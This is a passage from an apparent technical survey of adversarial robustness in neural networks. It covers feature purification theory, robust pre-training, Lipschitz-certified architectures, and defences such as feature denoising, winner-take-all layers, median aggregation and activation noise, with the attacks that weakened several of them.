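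Neurons with the ReLU activation, which outputs $\max(u, 0)$ for an input $u$, can apply such a threshold. Leaving out a smoothing term, Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \left[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i^\top x - b)\right],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight vector of neuron $i$ and $b$ is the threshold. The two terms let a neuron respond to its pattern with either sign. The network would be robust if each $w_i$ were a single dictionary vector.

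### How the mixture forms

Training starts from random weights. By chance, some neurons start out slightly better aligned with one pattern than with the rest, and gradient descent enlarges that component until it dominates. Accuracy stays near 50% during this phase. Once the loss begins to fall, a second component builds up in every neuron. Each gradient step adds an average of the training inputs, weighted by their labels, and this average points partly along $\sum_j w_j^\star M_j$, the direction that contains every pattern at once. The contribution along this direction is never negative, because the label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^\star z_j$ and their product is therefore at least zero. After clean training, a typical successful neuron has the form

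$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\, M_j + \sum_{j' \ne j} \Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w_{j'}^\star M_{j'}.$$

The symbol $\Theta(\cdot)$ means "of this order, up to a constant". The sum on the right is the dense mixture, which contains nearly every pattern in the dictionary, each with a tiny weight. Clean training doesn't remove the mixture because the mixture has almost no effect on natural inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li note that it would build up even if every neuron started as a pure dictionary vector.

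This example uses $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 27$, sets every $w_j^\star$ and every constant to 1, and ignores the noise. The 27 active patterns have strengths of $\pm 0.19$, so the input has length 1. Each pattern in the mixture has weight $27/10{,}000 = 0.0027$. On a clean input, positive and negative strengths partly cancel and their sum is typically about 1 in size, so the mixture adds about 0.003 to the neuron's input. The neuron's own pattern, when present, adds 0.19.

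An attacker can push all 10,000 patterns the same way. The mixture has length $0.0027 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.27$, so a perturbation aligned with it adds 0.27 times the perturbation's length to each neuron's input. For a perturbation of length 0.15, this is 0.04, too little to activate a silent neuron, whose threshold is about 0.1. But all 27 active neurons shift in the same direction, which moves the network's score by about 1.1. The score on a typical clean input is no larger than about 1, so the prediction flips. Without the mixture, the same perturbation would move the score by only 0.04.

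### What the theorems prove

Allen-Zhu and Li state their main results for $k = d^{0.36}$, which is about 27 when $d$ is 10,000. The results are asymptotic in $d$ and hold with high probability over the random initialization.

Under clean training, the error on new, unperturbed data tends to zero, but the error under attack tends to 100% once the $\ell_2$ budget reaches $1/k^{0.5+10c}$, where $c$ is a small constant (Theorem 5.1). This holds with weight decay, with unlimited training data and for more training steps than any fixed power of $d$, so overfitting does not explain the vulnerability. The harmful perturbation points along $\sum_j w_j^\star M_j$, with the sign that opposes the true label. It depends on the data but not on the particular network, so it also causes errors in independently trained networks, which is one explanation of why attacks transfer.

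Theorem 5.2 makes the formula for the weights precise. Every neuron has at most a constant number of large components, and at least on the order of $d$ neurons have exactly one. The average size of the remaining components is $k/d$, up to a factor of $d^c$.

Theorem 5.3 considers adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained weights and uses an $\ell_2$ budget of at most $1/k^{0.5+c}$. The error against the attack algorithm used in training tends to zero, whichever algorithm that is. If it is the one-step fast gradient method, the error tends to zero against *every* perturbation within the budget. Training against a poor attack doesn't guarantee this, because a network can resist that attack while keeping part of the mixture. The weights change very little during adversarial training, and the squared length of the total change is a vanishing fraction of their own squared length.

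For budgets in the narrow range between $1/k^{0.5+10c}$ and $1/k^{0.5+c}$, the clean-trained network almost always fails and the adversarially trained one almost never does. In the illustration, an attacker who uses the best direction against each network needs a perturbation only about 1.8 times as long after purification, and this ratio grows very slowly with $d$ at the same sparsity. With 90 active patterns instead of 27, the ratio would be about nine. The theory therefore best explains a large gain in robustness when the number of active patterns is fairly close to its limit of $\sqrt{d}$. In Theorem 5.4, a parallel result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, clean training fails at a budget near $1/k^2$ and adversarial training succeeds at one near $1/k^{1.75}$.

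Allen-Zhu and Li also proved a lower bound on the robust error of simpler models. One is the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which each neuron keeps its random starting features and training only changes how the model combines them. Even on noiseless data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, the kernel's robust error is at least about one half for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of just $1/k^{100}$, when $k$ is a suitable small power of $d$. Polynomials of constant degree, including linear classifiers, have the same problem. No training algorithm can help, because these models cannot suppress many weak signals while still passing the strong ones. Microsoft Research's plain-language account of the work contrasts this result with the view that networks are fragile because they are too complex. In this setting, a robust classifier needs the extra complexity, although clean training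 doesn't make good use of it.

### Experiments on image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, starting from either random weights or weights learned by clean training. Each cell below gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
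| Adversarial, from random weights | 61.4% (82.3%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 42.3% (64.3%) |
| Adversarial, from clean-trained weights | 61.9% (83.9%) | 46.0% (73.7%) | 60.0% (79.2%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

The starting point for adversarial training makes little difference, so the theory's assumption that training starts from weights trained on clean data seems harmless. The attacks used four or seven steps of PGD, and stronger attacks would probably lower the measured robustness.

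To see how far the weights move, Allen-Zhu and Li examined one layer at a time. They trained the whole network adversarially, froze the layers before the chosen one and reset the rest to random values. They trained the reset layers first on clean images, then on adversarial images with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. After clean training, clean accuracy was above 80% and robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen early layers came from a robust network. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was above 65% and robust accuracy was above 42%.

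For each neuron they measured the correlation between its weights $w$ before the adversarial stage and $w'$ after it:

$$\theta(w, w') = \frac{|\langle w, w' \rangle|}{\|w\|_2 \, \|w'\|_2}.$$

Feature purification predicts that most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training are highly correlated with each other, but only weakly correlated with their random initialization. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.8 as an example threshold for a high correlation and 0.2 for a low one, and report that ResNet-34 and AlexNet fit this pattern. In the illustration above, the weights before and after removing the mixture would have a correlation of 0.97.

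The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial stage once its accuracy matched that of the first stage, because longer training could change individual neurons too much, for example by making two of them swap roles. A small change was enough to make the layers robust, but longer training might have moved the weights further from the clean ones. The correlation also doesn't show that the part removed was a dense mixture.

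The perturbations themselves allow a more direct test, because attacks on clean-trained networks should be dense if those networks contain dense mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt 100 images, and the perturbations computed for them, from as few features of a robust network as possible. Perturbations aimed at robust networks needed fewer features and looked more like real images than those aimed at clean-trained networks. They repeated the test on three architectures.

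### The limits of the theory

Whether clean training produces a fragile network depends heavily on the data model. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that on some datasets, such as well-behaved mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, clean training already finds the most robust classifier. In their theory, fragility comes from the combination of gradient descent and sparse data. They call their work provisional because natural images have more structure than sparsity and the proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

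Allen-Zhu and Li also set the threshold $b$ by hand, raising it during clean training and stopping at a chosen value. The negative result holds despite this help, because the mixture forms even though every neuron has a well-tuned threshold. The positive result depends more on the hand-set threshold, since a network that learned its own thresholds might not filter out weak signals as well. They say that gradient descent would raise the thresholds on its own if the data contained enough noise concentrated in individual patterns, but they omit the proof.

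For an agnostic defender, Theorem 5.3 removes only the uncertainty about the attack algorithm. The defender still has to choose the norm and budget in advance.

The theory also predicts no loss of clean accuracy, because an error that tends to zero under every allowed perturbation must also tend to zero without one. In the table, however, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use the mixture formula to suggest why. Suppose each class has two features, and 60% of images show both while the rest show only one. A network that has learned one feature can reduce its clean error by learning the other. In adversarial training, the new feature comes with its own mixture that is not yet purified, which can raise the loss on images the network already classified correctly. The network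 may then never learn the second feature, and so misclassify images that show only that feature.

Zhou and Pei therefore use the predictions of a network trained on clean data as training labels, and add steps that make those labels easier to learn. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than related methods. In their derivation, they misread $k$ as the number of classes, when it is the number of active patterns. They also chose by hand the values in the numerical example where learning the second feature does harm. The misreading does not undermine their general argument, which needs only a mixture that is large at first. The argument is a plausible hypothesis, but it does not follow from Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems.

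Purification can also fail on new data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a training set in which the network cannot learn the useful signal in some samples. It proves that an adversarially trained network still learns the useful feature in the other samples but memorises noise from at least one of the unlearnable ones. Robust error then tends to zero on the training set but is at least about one half on the test set.

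### Cleaning features or replacing them

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, reached a different conclusion, proving that adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. Their model divides each image into patches and gives every class a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. The network's response to a weak input grows roughly as the input's cube, so early learning of a feature depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over all patches. In an invented example, one patch of strength 1 contributes 1, while 1,000 patches of strength 0.3 contribute 27. A network trained on clean images therefore learns mainly the non-robust feature, which an attacker with a budget of about 0.3 can erase or replace. Li and Li also report supporting experiments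 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

The two theories disagree about whether adversarial training changes which features a network relies on, largely because they assume different data. Allen-Zhu and Li's dictionary has no separate brittle features for training to remove, while Li and Li include one in every class. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because the dense direction $\sum_j w_j^\star M_j$ is correlated with the label and easy to reverse, so it would count as a non-robust feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a third form of fragility, in which gradient descent makes each neuron a weighted average of several useful features, even though a perfectly robust network exists for the same data.

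Feature counts in trained networks give mixed evidence. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduced Gorton and Lewis's finding that adversarial training reduces superposition in small networks, and found that adversarially trained networks dropped more features at every sparsity level tested. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, describes the features such networks lose as mostly non-robust. These results fit Li and Li's account better than pure cleaning. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the narrowest networks lost features under adversarial training while wide ones gained them, even on a ten-class problem. A network with spare capacity may be able to add robust features where a small one has to drop others, and neither theorem covers that case.

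### Robust pre-training

Adversarial training takes much more computation than clean training. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which it took 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with one hour for clean training. It would help if a developer could do it once, in pre-training, and others could then train only a new output layer on clean data for their own tasks.

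Xing and colleagues studied this with nearly the same sparse data, but they compared the best possible networks instead of following gradient descent. If each neuron responds to one pattern, an attacker can influence the output only through the $k$ patterns present in the input. If each neuron mixes $m$ patterns, the attacker can use about $mk$ patterns through the active neurons, so an attack of size $\epsilon$ does damage of order $\epsilon\sqrt{mk}$ instead of $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. Many networks with mixed neurons reach the lowest clean loss, so clean training does not favor networks with pure neurons. A network that comes close to the lowest adversarial loss must have nearly all its neurons purified, which increases its clean loss by order $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. Unlike Theorem 5.3, this result allows for a trade-off with clean performance.

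The same happens in contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels to tell whether two views come from the same image. The network multiplies the representations of the two views. If an attack adds a false pattern to one view and the other view comes from the same image, the other view's representation has a zero for that pattern, so the product does not change. A view of a different image may contain the pattern, and then the product changes. Purification therefore comes almost entirely from pairs of views from different images.

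Xing and colleagues also proved that a purified network stays robust when a user trains a new output layer on clean data. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using PGD attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Pre-training | Training of the new output layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
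| Adversarial, with labels | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

Adversarial training without a separate second stage gave 81.0% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy, so most of the robustness survived the second stage. The second row shows that an output layer can do little to make a fragile representation robust. Both stages in this table used CIFAR-10, which makes the transfer easy, but Xing and colleagues observed similar results after pre-training on CIFAR-100.

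*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) extends the idea, in theory, to models that adapt without changing their weights. It studies a simplified transformer that receives a few labelled examples in its input and then classifies a new point. After adversarial pre-training, the transformer approaches the best possible robust accuracy on tasks it was not trained on, although the examples it receives are clean. Standard pre-training does not achieve this even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, adversarial pre-training can lower clean accuracy, and more data doesn't prevent this. The proof covers linear transformers and Gaussian data, a much simpler setting than a commercial language model.

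*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tries to avoid adversarial pre-training. It leaves an ordinary pre-trained model frozen and trains a robust autoencoder, without access to the model, to process the inputs first.

### What robust representations look like

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the representations of clean-trained and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, mainly on a nine-class version of ImageNet. They changed a source image until its representation matched that of a target image, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their filtered datasets.

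In one experiment, a source image was altered until its representation closely matched a target image's. With a clean-trained network, the altered image usually still looked like the source. Two images can therefore look completely different to a person and still give the output layer almost identical inputs. With a robust network, the altered image came to resemble the target. This also happened with images from classes outside the training data, and when the starting point was random noise.

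Engstrom and colleagues then limited the $\ell_2$ size of the change to the source image. In the clean-trained network, a small change brought the source's representation close to the target's. In the robust network, they could not get close until the limit was much larger than the training budget. This is their best quantitative evidence, because most of their other comparisons rely on looking at pictures. It suggests that adversarial training affects how the representation responds to changes well beyond the training budget, though the distance between representations does not measure robust accuracy.

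Researchers also changed images to make one coordinate of the representation as large as possible. With robust networks, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, and the same coordinate gave the same pattern from different starting images. Stopping the process early added the pattern to a photograph and left the rest of its content in place. With networks trained only on clean images, the process mostly produced meaningless textures.

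Allen-Zhu and Li got similar pictures from deeper layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 steps of plain gradient ascent. They think dense mixtures spoil the pictures from clean-trained networks, because a mixture of every pattern doesn't look like anything. Xing and colleagues also found more uniform colours and fewer small variations in the first-layer filters of adversarially trained networks. These results agree, but all come from image networks and depend largely on visual judgement.

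Elimadi ran a related test on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Starting from the same weights, Elimadi trained one copy normally and others on adversarial perturbations of the vectors that represent the input words. The attack raised the loss by 1.642 in the normal copy and by 0.362 in the robust copy chosen for comparison. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer autoencoder features were active on a task that involves working out which of two people receives something. Both copies did this task with over 99% accuracy, so a loss of skill on it does not explain the difference. The robust copy did worse on a second task, which asks for a later year than the one given, scoring 0.442 against the normal copy's 0.671.

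Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of connections inside each model that reproduced its behaviour on the first task. Recovering 95% of the behaviour took about 2,000 connections in the robust model and 16,000 in the ordinary one. At 85% both models needed about 1,000, and at 70% the ordinary model needed fewer than the robust one. Adversarial training seems to have removed many small contributions that the ordinary model needed for the last part of its performance. This is roughly what we would expect from purification, but Elimadi did not test for dense mixtures, and the result comes from one small model.

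## Network structures built to damp noise

Some defences change a network's design, rather than only its weights as adversarial training does, so that each layer passes on less of the noise it receives. This requires no model of the attack, so it suits a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect. However, for several of these designs, much of the reported robustness comes from training or from weak testing.

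### Layers that cannot stretch distances

The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, this is the largest singular value, written $\|W\|$. The ReLU activation never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. If a perturbation has length $\|\delta\|_2$, it has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\|_2$ after the first layer, at most $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\|_2$ after the second, and so on. For a network with $K$ layers and class scores $z(x)$, this gives

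$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad L = \prod_{l=1}^{K} \|W_l\|.$$

A limit on how far the scores can move is also a limit on how far the lead of one class over another can shrink. The lead of class $y$ over class $k$ is $(e_y - e_k)^\top z$, where $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_y - e_k$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the lead changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. If $M(x)$ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, the prediction cannot change as long as

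$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing it takes only one pass through the network, because the scores give $M(x)$ and the weights already determine $L$.

Suppose three layers have norms 2, 1.5 and 1, so that $L = 3$, and the top two scores are 4.0 and 2.8. The certified radius is $1.2 / (1.414 \times 3) \approx 0.28$, and no shorter $\ell_2$ perturbation can change the answer, whatever algorithm is used to search for one. But with 50 layers of norm 1.1, the bound on $L$ is about 117 and the radius falls to 0.007. The network usually stretches perturbations by much less than the bound, but the certified radius has to be calculated from the bound.

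Designers get around this by building layers whose norm is exactly 1. An orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, is the standard choice. BRONet, a network that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, describe, uses

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where training can change $V$ freely. $W$ reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions alone, so it cannot change a length. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead update orthogonal matrices directly, with steps that keep them orthogonal apart from small numerical errors, which they correct periodically. To mix information between neighbouring pixels, they shift some channels by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances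 only if it is a shift of this kind, possibly with the sign reversed.

An orthogonal layer passes noise on at its original size rather than damping it, so the prediction is safe only if the margin is large enough. Training has to produce that margin. With an ordinary loss, the certificates would be valid but close to zero, so designers penalise any example whose margin is below $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$ for a target budget $\epsilon$. A large margin also means little unless $L$ is known. On one CIFAR-10 image in Brau and colleagues' tutorial, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

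Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while testing with attacks gives an upper bound. These are the best CIFAR-10 results from the two papers for $\ell_2$ budgets, as Hu and colleagues report them.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
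|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255. BRONet had reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, though with the help of generated images. At a budget of 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an older and much smaller network. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each budget, and clean accuracy was 57.0% for the smaller budget and 41.0% for the larger one. So the designer still has to choose a budget to train for, even though a certificate can be read off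 for any budget.

These budgets are small. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 is about 0.14. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, producing a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, about twelve times as long. A certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of at most 0.0025, less than one brightness level. The certificate therefore holds against any attack algorithm that stays within the $\ell_2$ budget, but it guarantees very little against attacks bounded in other norms.

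Lipschitz-based certification also depends on careful arithmetic. A common way to compute $\|W\|$ approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an experiment in which flaws in a published certifier caused it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found false certificates even from a certifier that computes exactly, because the network itself rounds its results. An adversary who controls the weights can exploit this rounding on ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. Murray's method adds a separate bound on the rounding error.

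Attention, the operation at the core of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a certified vision transformer based on shifts, with 71.8% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. These results don't show how ordinary convolutional and attention networks compare on unseen noise. Certification by adding random noise and taking a vote avoids the Lipschitz problem, since it works with any classifier.

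### Smoothing the feature maps

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added blocks to a network that smooth out the noise that attacks produce in its feature maps. If $h_i$ is the vector of activations at position $i$, their main version computes a weighted average over all positions,

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j s(h_i, h_j)\, h_j,$$

where $s$ is larger for more similar activations and $C_i$ is the sum of the weights. A learned linear layer then processes the result, and the block adds it back to $h_i$. The addition keeps detail that smoothing would blur, and training determines how strongly the block acts. The block is part of the network during training too, unlike methods that use feedback to correct activations at test time.

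If $m$ positions carry independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise's standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. But an attacker who can push all $m$ positions in the same direction shifts the average by the full amount. The attacker can find pixel changes that do this by computing gradients through the averaging block. The block can therefore help only to the extent that a tight limit on pixel changes makes such coordinated shifts hard to produce.

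Xie and colleagues combined the blocks with adversarial training on ImageNet and tested with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Each attack counted as successful only if it produced a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that can succeed with any error. A ResNet-152 with the blocks kept 55.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, where the best earlier result was 27.9%, and 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The same ResNet-152, adversarially trained without the blocks, came within about three points of these results in both tests, so nearly all of the improvement over earlier work came from better adversarial training.

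### Keeping only the strongest activations

Thresholds have a better theoretical basis. In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse data, a network resists small attacks by ignoring weak signals, and a winner-take-all layer seems to do this automatically by zeroing all but the $k$ largest activations:

$$\phi_k(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

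Noise in an activation far below the cutoff disappears, but noise close to the cutoff can be amplified. With $k = 1$, the activations $(1.00, 0.99)$ become $(1.00, 0)$. If noise changes them to $(0.99, 1.00)$, the output is $(0, 1.00)$. An input change of length 0.014 therefore produces an output change of length 1.41, a hundred times as large. This factor grows without bound as the two activations get closer, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

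Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed the layer as a defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* and regarded these jumps as an advantage. The gradient changes whenever the set of winners changes. In a wide network, this happens so often that the gradient at an image is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away. This makes gradient-based attacks fail, but it gives no reason to think there are fewer adversarial examples nearby.

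In 2020, Croce and Hein's attacks cut the reported robust accuracy of a winner-take-all network from 52.4% to 18.50%, less than half of what one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept under the same attacks. The same year, Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss at many random points around the image, used these measurements to estimate the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, and followed that slope. Smoothing averages out the jumps in the loss, so PGD works again. These results give little sign that winner-take-all layers make a network safer.

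### A median in place of a sum

An ordinary neuron computes $z = \sum_d a_d x_d$, where $a_d$ are its weights and $x_d$ its $D$ inputs. This equals $D$ times the mean of the contributions $a_d x_d$, and a single extreme value can move a mean as far as it likes. Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, replace the mean with something close to a median. They choose the $z$ that minimises

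$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left| a_d x_d - \frac{z}{D} \right|.$$

With squares in place of absolute values, the solution would be the ordinary sum. To find the new solution, the layer starts from the ordinary sum and repeatedly computes a weighted average,

$$z^{(t+1)} = D\,\frac{\sum_d w_d\, a_d x_d}{\sum_d w_d}, \qquad w_d = \frac{1}{\left|a_d x_d - z^{(t)}/D\right|},$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Contributions far from the current average get little weight. Hou and colleagues usually run only a few rounds.

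The five contributions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 sum to 1.0, and five times their median is also 1.0. If an attacker raises one of the 0.2s to 5.2, the sum jumps to 6.0 but the median stays at 0.2. If the attacker raises every contribution by 0.1, both the sum and five times the median rise to 1.5. An $\ell_\infty$ attack resembles the second case because it makes many small changes that all push in the same direction. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the layer helps less against $\ell_\infty$ attacks than against attacks that limit the number of changed pixels or the $\ell_2$ length of the change.

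In a trained network the mean and the median often differ, so a complete switch ruins its accuracy. The actual layer therefore outputs $\lambda z_{\text{sum}} + (1-\lambda) z_{\text{median}}$, and Hou and colleagues use it in three modes:

- In the first mode, they leave the trained weights alone and set one value of $\lambda$ by hand for all layers.
- In the second, they keep the weights frozen but learn a separate $\lambda$ for each layer.
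- In the third, they train the weights and every $\lambda$ together for a few passes through the data.

They tried all three on MNIST, using a network with three fully connected layers and the one-step gradient attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.4% | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| First mode, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 84.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
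| Second mode | 81.5% | 61.2% | 20.1% |
| Third mode | 86.1% | 75.8% | 39.8% |

The second and third modes used adversarial examples in training, so part of their gain comes from that training rather than the median. The first mode used none, so its increase from 2.6% to 50.0% is a better measure of the layer's effect. But the attack takes only one step, so it can easily miss adversarial examples.

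The first mode did much worse on a narrow ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The unmodified network had 67.89% clean accuracy and 41.46% under PGD at 8/255, so it must already have been adversarially trained. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.9 lowered these figures to 59.23% and 40.03%, and at 0.4 accuracy fell to chance. The first mode did raise accuracy at 16/255 by about six points. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate build up from layer to layer. The second mode raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 44.09%, and the third raised it to 50.89%.

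Hou and colleagues also measured how far attacks moved the hidden activations of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The total absolute change at the input was similar for the two versions, 93.2 with ordinary layers and 90.1 with the new ones. At the fourth layer, it was 9.84 with ordinary layers and 2.21 with the new ones. A noise-damping layer should reduce the change in this way, but they did not divide the changes by the size of the clean activations, and a network with smaller activations would show smaller changes without being any safer.

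### Random activations

A random layer outputs $\tilde h = h + \eta$, where $h$ is the layer's input activations and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $C$, drawn afresh each time the network runs. This could make a network robust in two ways. The later layers might learn to ignore the directions in which the noise varies, and therefore ignore an attacker's changes in those directions. Or the noise might only make the attacker's gradients unreliable.

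Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether the shape of the noise matters. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing images, and recorded how altered images changed the activations of its second layer. They then injected three kinds of noise, all with the same average variance per neuron. The first had the full covariance of the recorded changes, so it varied most in the directions where the altered images had moved the activations most. The second matched the variance of each neuron but not the correlations between neurons. The third was equally strong in all directions. Finally, they froze the layers up to the noise and retrained the later ones on unaltered images.

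| Alteration | Full covariance | Separate variances | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, budget 0.16 | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack, budget 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |

AutoPGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The figures for blur and rotation are good evidence that noise can improve the network, because those images were made without gradients and there was no attacker to hamper. Since the second layer was frozen, the noise changed only how the later layers use its representation.

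The 33% accuracy under AutoPGD is harder to explain. Randomness alone does not account for it, because equal noise should also disturb the gradients, yet it gave only 4%. But noise with the full covariance is strongest in the directions that attacks use, where it may also distort the gradients most. The gradient-free Square Attack was less effective than AutoPGD, whereas gradient masking usually produces the opposite result. However, Square Attack compares the network's outputs before and after each random change, and noise in the outputs can make those comparisons unreliable too.

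Two experiments that Preble and colleagues do not report would help settle this. An attacker could average the gradient over many draws of the noise, as Croce and Hein did with other randomised models. Researchers could also retrain the later layers with noise and then switch it off before the attack, so that any remaining robustness would have to come from the weights.

The most useful result for a defender who doesn't know which gradient-based attack to expect is that the noise covariance doesn't have to come from that attack. Noise shaped by one gradient-based attack worked about equally well against the others. Noise shaped by the network's response to images with plain Gaussian noise, which requires no attack at all, did almost as well at small attack budgets and slightly better at large ones. For natural changes to the images, the noise had to match the type of change. For example,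 noise derived from rotated images gave little or no protection against blur.

### Many resolutions and many votes

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines several of these ideas. Its network receives a stack of copies of the image, each made by shrinking the image, adding random noise, enlarging it to its original size and adding noise again. Linear classifiers make predictions from several intermediate layers as well as the last, on the theory that an attack on the final layer will not fool all the others.

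A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' class scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and takes the third-highest value for each class. Like the median, this prevents one extreme score from deciding the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

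They also had evidence of a kind that had previously pointed to real robustness. Changing a blank image until the network classified it as a cat produced cat-like features, as it does with adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and attacked it with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They first tested the original attack on a modified network built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the original claim. The figures below are averages over ten runs on 100 test images, and each attack from the fourth row on extends the one above it.

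| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
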